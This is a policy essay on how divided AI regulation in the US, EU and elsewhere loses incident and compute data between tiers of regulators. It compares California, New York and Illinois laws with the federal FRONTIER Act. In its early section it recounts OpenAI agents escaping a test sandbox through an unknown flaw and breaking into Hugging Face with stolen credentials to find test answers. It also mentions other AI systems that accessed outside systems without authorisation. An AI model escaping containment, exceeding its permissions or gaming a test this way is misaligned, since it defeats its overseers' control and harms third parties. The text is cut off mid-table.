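# How divided AI regulation affects what central authorities learn about incidents and computing power

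## How information is lost between tiers of regulators

In most large jurisdictions, more than one government or agency oversees artificial intelligence. Several US states have their own laws on the most capable models, but according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local, the country still has no comprehensive federal AI law. In the European Union, authorities in the member countries enforce much of the AI Act alongside the European Commission. Britain and India rely largely on regulators of single sectors, such as finance and medicine. Each of these bodies learns about accidents and about the companies it supervises, but the rules for passing that information on differ from place to place.

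The central authority is the body responsible for monitoring AI across the whole jurisdiction, whether a federal agency, the European Commission or a national ministry. A lower tier is a regulator below or beside it, such as a state, a province, an EU member country or a sector regulator. Incident data are reports that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, escaped control or was stolen. Compute data are figures on the computing power that developers use to train models or that operators have installed in data centres.

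Some laws use computing power to decide who must report incidents, so an authority without compute data may not know which companies should be reporting to it. The US state laws and the federal bill on the subject define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models must report any "critical safety incident". The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", for reportable harm or malfunction.

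### One hack, a state office and the FBI

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the attack, relying mostly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetches software libraries. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other things, to break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the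 intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its testing.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. The office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. But on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED attributed this to two limits in the law, which covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A California Assembly analysis of the bill put the threshold for catastrophe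 at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no duty to file a report, and the state had no mandatory report to pass to Washington.

A national authority did learn of the attack through another channel. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after someone had notified the FBI. That person was probably from Hugging Face, which said it had reported the incident to law enforcement, though The National (2026) noted that its statement gave no details. When the newspaper asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment and the White House cyber office had not answered by publication. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement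 and other government authorities, but it remains unclear whom it told and when.

California eventually acted under other laws. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Much of the public record about the hack comes from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom it gave conditional access. Mission Local reports that those investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

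As far as anyone has shown, no regulator withheld information from another in this case. Cases where a regulator knows something and does not pass it on need a different remedy.

### Six points of loss

Information can be lost at several points before it reaches the central authority. The event may not be reportable, or the company may not report it. If the company does report it, the lower tier may keep the report, alter it, or refuse to hand it over. Secrecy law may also bar the lower tier from sharing the report, or the two tiers' formats may not match.

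The Hugging Face hack did not meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. Mission Local lists other events of 2026 that California's law did not cover, including unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems to those of outside organisations, and an episode in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. A threshold is useful because an office that receives reports of every minor fault may overlook the serious ones, and the emergency office's spokesperson said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But the companies themselves now think the threshold is in the wrong place. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. In October, according to the Russian-language news report *Anthropic и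 OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed wider incident reporting to the governor, to include cases where a model gets round its restrictions or acts beyond its permissions.

Other jurisdictions often have no incident-reporting duty that could be widened. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no provision requiring anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

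Where no duty to report incidents exists, or nobody enforces it, the company decides whether to report. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the year before, and said after the shooting that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities. The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged in advance. According to the province, OpenAI did not mention its concerns about the shooter, so the province had no warning to forward. A day later, OpenAI asked for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports the force's confirmation that OpenAI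 contacted it after the shooting.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, asked the federal government to set a threshold for when AI companies must go to the police, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*. OpenAI promised in a letter to the federal minister Evan Solomon to set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement.

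It is hard to know how much companies keep to themselves. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues that organisations may track AI failures internally but have little reason to tell outsiders without a rule or a reward. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that voluntary initiatives currently handle most reporting. Even under a mandate, compliance can be uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

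If the company does report, the lower tier may have a forwarding duty, a legal obligation to pass the report to the central authority, or only forwarding discretion, a legal permission to do so. California's emergency office, for example, may send reports to the federal government but need not. When forwarding is discretionary, a central authority that receives no reports cannot tell from that alone whether nothing happened or the lower tier received reports and did not forward them.

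Secrecy laws can bar one agency from sharing information with another. Milder ones only keep reports from the public. California's statute, in the copy hosted by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not from other agencies. This protection may increase what central authorities learn, since a company that fears publicity will write a less detailed report.

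Reports that do arrive may be hard to combine. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several reporting frameworks and finds that they call for different technical and operational details. The European Commission at first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause was, and leaves the definitive cause for the final report. The frameworks from the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are designed to capture causes in detailed categories from the start. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* finds that incident databases are also difficult to combine because they have no common schema.

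Definitions of basic terms also vary. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability, without a computing power threshold, and its definition of an AI incident requires actual consequences, such as injury or property loss. If one regulator used that incident definition and another also counted near misses, their totals would not be comparable. A shared form with the same categories and a common case number would solve much of this problem, but it would not make an unwilling regulator report.

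Finally, the lower tier may alter a report or openly refuse to send it. Local officials in China, for instance, have tampered with pollution monitors. Alteration is harder to notice than refusal, because central authorities add the false figure to the national total without knowing to look for the true one.

### Why a regulator keeps a report

Economists would describe much of this as a principal–agent problem. In the standard account, from Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a principal delegates decisions to an agent whose interests differ slightly from its own. The principal can spend money on monitoring, and the agent can spend money to show good faith, but some loss usually remains. For incident data, the central authority is the principal, and the agent is the lower-tier regulator, which reads the incident report first.

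The principal-agent model fits a federation less well. An EU member country acts partly for the Union when it enforces EU law, but California does not act for the federal government when it enforces a California statute, and its officials answer to California's voters. A state official who withholds a report may therefore be doing the job as those voters want it done, so a central authority can't count on loyalty and has to look at incentives.

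A simple condition captures them. The lower tier forwards a report when

$$B + qF > C$$

Here $B$ is the help the regulator expects in return for reporting, such as technical analysis or a warning about similar events elsewhere. $q$ is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and $F$ is the penalty if they do. $C$ is the harm to the regulator from exposure, which could be embarrassment over weak supervision, a quarrel with a large local employer, or losing control of the case to a federal agency.

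If $C$ is larger than $B$, the condition becomes $q > (C - B)/F$. With invented values of 1 for the help ($B$), 4 for the harm from exposure ($C$) and 10 for the penalty ($F$), the regulator forwards the information only if it thinks the chance of discovery ($q$) is above 30%. If a promise of confidential handling cuts the harm from exposure to 2, the threshold falls to 10%.

Under forwarding discretion there is no penalty, so $F$ is zero and the middle term disappears. The centre then receives only the reports that the lower tier gains by sending. A forwarding duty sets a value for $F$, but because $F$ is multiplied by $q$, the duty changes very little unless there are both a penalty and inspections.

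| Remedy | Effect on the lower tier's choice |
|---|---|
| Forwarding duty with a penalty | Raises $F$ above zero |
| Audit right: the central authority may inspect the lower tier's records for itself | Raises $q$ |
| Parallel reporting: the company sends the same event to two or more regulators separately | Gives the centre its own copy, and raises $q$ because it can compare |
| Analysis, staff or warnings from the centre in return for reports | Raises $B$ |
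| Confidential handling at the centre | Lowers $C$ |
| Direct reporting: the company or measuring device reports to the centre with no lower tier in between | Removes the choice |
| Preemption: a federal law displaces state law on the same matter | Can remove the state's reports altogether, and helps the centre only if a federal duty replaces them |

The condition treats a regulator as one person making a calculation, but a report may also sit unread because the office is short of staff. It applies only where the lower tier has the report and may lawfully send it. Direct reporting removes the regulator's choice, but a company still weighs similar considerations when deciding what to disclose. If it expects every report to reach a federal prosecutor, disclosure becomes riskier and it may tell the state less. A duty to forward reports could therefore reduce the information available to forward.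 Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for AI companies.

### Twelve incidents and a threshold of five

A few missing reports can keep a regulator from recognising a pattern. Suppose one flaw in a widely used model causes twelve similar incidents, divided evenly among four regulators, and an analyst needs five reports to recognise the pattern. Each regulator has only three, so none can recognise it alone, however careful its staff.

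Now let each regulator forward each report with probability $p$, independently of all the others. The chance that the centre receives at least five is

$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{12} \binom{12}{k} p^k (1-p)^{12-k}$$

If $p$ is one half, the centre receives six reports on average and has about an 81% chance of receiving at least five. If the reports must pass through two tiers that each forward half, $p$ falls to one quarter, the average falls to three reports, and the chance of receiving at least five falls to about 16%. The extra tier could be a local office below a national regulator, or the companies themselves if they report only half of their incidents.

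Modest improvements at each tier recover most of the loss. If both tiers forward four reports in five, the chance is about 97%.

It is optimistic to assume that each report is forwarded independently, because regulators tend to follow a policy, so an office that forwards one report forwards them all. If each of the four offices has a 50% chance of forwarding its whole file, the centre needs files from at least two offices, and its chance of receiving enough reports falls from 81% to 69%. If all four take the same legal advice and act alike, the chance is 50%. A shared interpretation of a secrecy statute can therefore do more damage than unrelated lapses that withhold the same average share of reports.

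Information can be lost even if every report reaches the central authority, because someone also has to compare the reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that every reporting duty it examined covers only what lies within a single actor's control, and that none requires anyone to aggregate reports across providers. The EU came closest to a complete chain, but its reporting still covered only one provider at a time.

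### The case for each arrangement

None of this shows that one national regulator should do everything. An old argument for divided power is that it allows experiments. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), compared a single state to a laboratory that can try a policy without risk to the rest of the country. California's AI law is a fair example. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it as a source of real-world evidence for federal policy and note that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that states can pioneer new policies while working toward harmonisation, which they considered critical to limiting the burden on developers.

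Local regulators may also know more than central ones. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted about 90% of US venture capital in 2026, half of it going to OpenAI and Anthropic. State officials in California are closer to those companies than most federal officials are, though the investment also gives the state a reason to regulate them leniently.

Divided regulation also provides a check on the central authority. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that two levels of government would restrain each other. A federal agency that receives every report can suppress them all, but a state with its own records and attorney general can act when the federal government will not. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that federal agencies may not compel or preempt local authority over AI. However, they also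 criticise the current American patchwork, arguing that talk of pluralism often obscures how private companies' systems take over public decisions without legislation or consent, while local institutions often lack the standing to intervene.

The argument for central collection rests mostly on the twelve incidents. Unlike a factory, a model can operate in many jurisdictions at once, so one flaw can surface in many places in the same week. The World Internet Conference wants governments to coordinate incident reporting so that a finding in one place helps protect others. Bommasani and colleagues add that a system for reporting adverse events can show regulators where to use their existing powers and where no regulator has any. Some politicians would also move regulation itself to the central level. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who had opposed an earlier and stricter state bill, told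 Mission Local after the hack that the federal level was the better place to regulate AI.

A single national collection also has risks. It would hold descriptions of unfixed weaknesses from every major developer, which would make it a target for theft, and a mistake in its reporting form would affect the whole country at once.

Most of the arguments for division, though, concern who may make rules and bring cases far more than who may hold a copy of a report. A state can keep its own statute, investigators and right to sue, and still send each incident report to a federal office on the day it arrives. Mei and Broyde's objection would apply if the federal government forced the state to do so, but not if the state chose to or if the company filed with both governments.

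## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have already enacted part of such an arrangement. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, and New York and Illinois will require the same from 1 January 2027. Officials in all three states may pass those reports to the federal government but don't have to.

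*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes one regulatory template behind California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace all three, according to a sponsor's summary cited in the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

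### California's reporting rule

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the cause of the incident or the computing power behind the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but doesn't have to, so an early report with little detail could be the only one the state gets.

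If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours. It can report to any appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, and the report does not have to go to Cal OES. For example, if a model's actions at a chemical plant injured two workers and put others in danger, the developer could meet the deadline by calling the county sheriff that night. The section does not require the sheriff to then tell Cal OES or a federal agency.

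National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes both the 24-hour and 15-day deadlines as deadlines for reporting to Cal OES. That would be the sensible design, but the Act's text is less clear, because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one. The developer probably must still file with Cal OES after making the 24-hour report, though a company could argue otherwise.

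Cal OES must review each report it receives from a developer. The office or the state Attorney General "may transmit" the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after that review. In doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This gives officials extra reasons to hold a report back, which count toward $C$ in the condition $B + qF > C$. The statute does not also require them to consider what could happen if the federal government never learns what the report contains.

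The forwarding clause also leaves out some of the information the state collects. Every three months or so, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries. The clause lets officials forward incident reports and whistleblower reports, but it doesn't mention the summaries. If a summary described an unreleased model that kept trying to evade monitoring, officials would have no express power to show it to a federal agency.

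California officials, whom the law requires to think hard about trade secrets, may also delay sharing incident reports with federal agencies because they would no longer control whether the reports stay secret. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but that exemption binds only the state's own agencies. Once a federal agency holds a copy, the federal Freedom of Information Act governs access to it. The federal act has its own exemption for confidential business information, so the report might well stay secret.

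From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor, but not to any federal body. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the office may have to remove a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved in an incident.

The section also lets Cal OES designate a future federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it does so. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law. The federal rule need not require any report to California, so designation could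 reverse the present arrangement. Companies would report directly to the federal government, and the state might not receive a copy.

Because Cal OES can designate guidance documents, a federal agency could receive incident reports even without the power to demand them. If the agency published guidance on how to file reports and Cal OES designated it, any developer that opted in would have to follow it or be in breach of state law. The federal government would then get reports directly without an act of Congress, although only from developers that had opted in.

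### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to revise it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade.

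Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and the reporting period can start sooner. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents both the deadline and the reasonable-belief rule as improvements on California's law.

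New York's officials also have more freedom to share what they receive. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, the act lets the office send incident reports to "other governmental entities at its discretion". The office can consider how severe the incident was, whether the danger continues and whether agencies need to coordinate, all of which could favour sending a report. It may also consider trade secrets and security, but unlike Cal OES it isn't obliged to. It can share the summaries of risks from internal use in the same way. Its power seems wide enough to cover regulators in other states, which are missing from California's list of recipients. However, the only recipient it must consider is New York's attorney general.

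New York's office can designate a federal standard much as Cal OES can, but a developer that follows that standard must still send New York a copy of each report when it sends one to the federal authorities.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's department has broad power to make rules under the state's act, while Cal OES has no such general power under California's. The department could probably use this power to ask for a fuller description of causes, or to commit itself to forwarding certain reports within a set time. It could not easily use a rule to make companies report events outside the statutory definition.

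In Illinois, developers will report incidents to both the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and the Attorney General. The details below come from the Senate's engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the signed act may differ in places. Developers have 72 hours to report once they have grounds to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Either office may send the report to the federal government, so one reluctant official can't block it. But the law requires both offices to "strongly consider" the same risks as in California, and both are likely to get similar legal advice.

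Illinois also bars companies from retaliating against some employees who take information directly to a federal authority. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. CalMatters (2025) describes whistleblower protection under California's law for the same kind of employee at companies such as Google and OpenAI. The Illinois protection gives federal authorities a source that depends on neither the company nor the state, but an employee must be willing to risk a career and may know only part of what happened.

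Illinois's agency must designate federal standards that qualify, while designation is optional in California and New York. Illinois's conditions are stricter because the federal standard must also require independent audits. As in California, the standard does not have to require a report to the state.

New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have registered with them. A federal agency could use these lists to see which companies should be filing reports. Illinois also requires each company to name a contact person to answer inquiries about the act from government bodies, but its published list will omit the contact details.

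All three states have the same weakness in enforcement. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large ones. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a company counts as large. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for later violations. Fines of this size are unlikely to determine whether a large company reports an embarrassing incident, and the prospect of a lawsuit or a leak probably matters more.

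### A theft of model weights under the three laws

Suppose a large developer with customers in all three states discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The table covers two versions of this event. In the first, nobody has been harmed. In the second, the thief has already used the model in an attack that injured hospital patients, and the developer learns of the theft and the injuries at the same time.

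| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft without injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Theft that results in injury | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 16 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Extra deadline if others are in imminent danger | 9 a.m. on 2 March, to any appropriate authority | Same | Same |
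| Sharing with Washington | Optional, and officials must strongly consider the risks | Optional | Optional, and officials must strongly consider the risks |
| Sharing with other states | Not on the list of recipients | Apparently allowed | Not on the list of recipients |
| Access under state public records law | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Copy for the state if the developer follows a designated federal standard | Not required | Required | Not required |
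| Annual report that would cover it | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The theft alone is not reportable in any of the three states, because the definition they share covers unauthorised access to weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A warning would be most useful before the thief uses the model, when federal agencies could look for the intruder and other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness. The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer who was sure the thief was about to attack would still have no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

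California's legislators chose this limit. While considering SB 53, they narrowed some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The worry that minor reports will overwhelm officials hardly applies to thefts of frontier models, because few companies have such models.

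The injury requirement can delay reports even when somebody is harmed. The developer would know about the theft and the hospital about the injuries, and it could take months for anyone to connect the two. A central authority would be well placed to do so, but these laws require the developer to report only once it has reason to believe the connection exists. By then, the information would have lost much of its value to the authority.

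Once the theft is reportable, four offices in three states would hold a report of it. If all four forwarded their reports, a federal analyst could count one theft as four unless somebody matched the files. The three laws require the same basic information, which makes matching easier, but they don't provide for a common case number. The shorter deadlines in the other states may also get reports to California sooner, because a company that has to write a report for New York within 72 hours has little reason to wait another 12 days before sending it to Cal OES.

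### Was the Hugging Face hack reportable?

The same definition has four categories. As far as is publicly known, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, which rules out two of them: access to model weights that results in death or injury, and loss of control that causes death or injury.

Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk. Such risks include a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents appear to have done both, but the harm must also reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and the hack was far too small to meet it.

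The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED cited this exclusion as one reason the hack did not count. That reading is open to question, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not whether agents would deceive the company or leave the test environment. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking through a technical barrier isn't necessarily deception. Cal OES's view that the hack fell short of the threshold therefore looks defensible, which suggests that the problem is the law's wording.

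New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so the hack would not have been reportable there either, even if their laws had already been in force.

A duty to report might have produced a written statement, by a fixed date, that an AI developer's own test had caused the attack. According to OpenAI's incident report and Fortune's coverage of it, the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July and OpenAI discovered its own part in it on 20 July. If the hack had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline counted from that discovery would have fallen on 23 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. According to Axios, the FBI had already heard about the intrusion, so a report to the state would not have been the federal government's first news of it.

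The hack might have appeared in one of OpenAI's quarterly summaries to Cal OES, if the company counted its testing as internal use. But those summaries are confidential, and the forwarding clause doesn't cover them. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit may be a better source, since a state can demand documents and testimony from a company it sues. However, Bonta filed it four months after the attack, too late to provide an early warning.

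*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said in a statement published by the institute that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate.

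### Proposals to widen California's law

In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued an executive order that convened a group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the order also directed state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. He also wanted to know how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

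Newsom presented the resulting 85-page plan in Washington on 18 November. It proposes that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the plan would extend incident disclosure to loss of control, in cases like the Hugging Face hack.

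Wiblin, who supports the plan and wants the state to go further in places, describes it in more detail in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. According to him, developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two, which is shorter than New York's deadline. The state would license independent evaluators with full access to people and information at the large companies, and the state would see the evaluators' findings without redactions. Companies would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power.

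Neither Wiblin nor Random Lengths News mentions any duty to forward reports to Washington, but the plan could still increase what Washington learns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers have 40 incidents in a year, four of them meet the present definition, and Cal OES forwards half of the reports it gets. Washington would receive two reports. A forwarding duty, fully obeyed, would raise that to four. A wider definition that covered 24 of the incidents would raise it to 12, even if Cal OES still forwarded only half, and both changes together would raise it to 24. When the threshold is as high as it is now, the definition can therefore be a larger obstacle than the lack of a forwarding duty. The figure of 12 assumes that Cal OES would keep forwarding half of the reports, which is optimistic if the additional incidents looked less serious.

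None of this is law yet. Wiblin notes that the legislature returns on 7 December and that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. If they passed it by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, has welcomed several parts of the plan, including the changes to incident reporting.

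Even with a wider definition, officials might not be able to find out what had happened. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises all three state laws for requiring incident reports without settling what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. New York and Illinois do require companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but these need not include incident logs. The gap would hurt a federal agency more than a state one, because the federal agency would receive forwarded reports later and have to go back to the company for everything else. The independent evaluators in California's plan could partly fill this gap if they arrived while the evidence still existed.

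Defenders of SB 53 see it as a first step. Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the law does too little to restrain companies, but it is less convincing on incident reports, because the state got no mandatory report about the year's best-known incident. Singer and colleagues also write that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of their writing group has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, while a member of their advisory group has joined OpenAI.

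There is still no official count of the reports Cal OES has received under the act, including on the agency's page about it. The agency's first annual report, due from January 2027, should provide one, though a low number could reflect either the high threshold or poor compliance.

The amendment that OpenAI proposed in August addresses a step before reporting. Chen reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which closely describes the Hugging Face hack. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took a week after that attack ended to trace it to its own agents.

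OpenAI opposed California legislation on AI safety in 2024 but now supports SB 53. It has suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard while Congress offers no federal framework. Under this approach, called "reverse federalism", the states first agree on a common model and Congress then adopts it. Matching definitions and forms would make reports from different states easier to combine. But officials would still not see incidents that no state requires to be reported, and copying the template would spread this gap. The template also would not settle who should receive reports at the national level. All three laws let state officials decide whether to forward reports, so Congress would have to write that part itself.

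## The FRONTIER Act: a federal bill on incident reporting

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents directly to a new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could ask for copies of the reports, but states could no longer impose their own reporting duties on developers.

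Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have stopped states from making laws about how companies build AI systems, for three years unless Congress renewed the freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption of state law and moved the safety provisions into a separate bill.

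### What companies would have to report

Under section 4(h), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The report must contain close to what California requires, but the Under Secretary can add to the contents by regulation, and could later require developers to report the cause of the incident or the computing power used for the model.

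The bill's definition of an incident is wider than the one the three states share. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control over a model both count even if nobody is hurt. The developer in the earlier example would therefore have to report the theft by 9 a.m. on 4 March. The exception for evaluations applies only to models that deceive their developers, so developers would still have to report a loss of control during a test.

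The Hugging Face hack would therefore probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A report would have been due on 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. One of them, Erin Houchin, mentioned an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, though, the public would learn little about such an incident. The reports would be confidential, and the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress and the President, due from January 2028, would contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

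A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would not cover the hack. It would require incident reports to be sent to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. If Congress passed both bills, two federal departments would hold overlapping sets of reports.

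H.R. 9925 has much the same gap as California's law for incidents that pose an imminent danger. The developer must report these to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, and the 72-hour rule for reporting to the Under Secretary applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule. A company could argue that it therefore need not report these incidents to the Under Secretary, which would leave a local police force with the only report and no duty to forward it.

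| | State laws | H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| First recipient | State offices | Under Secretary of Commerce |
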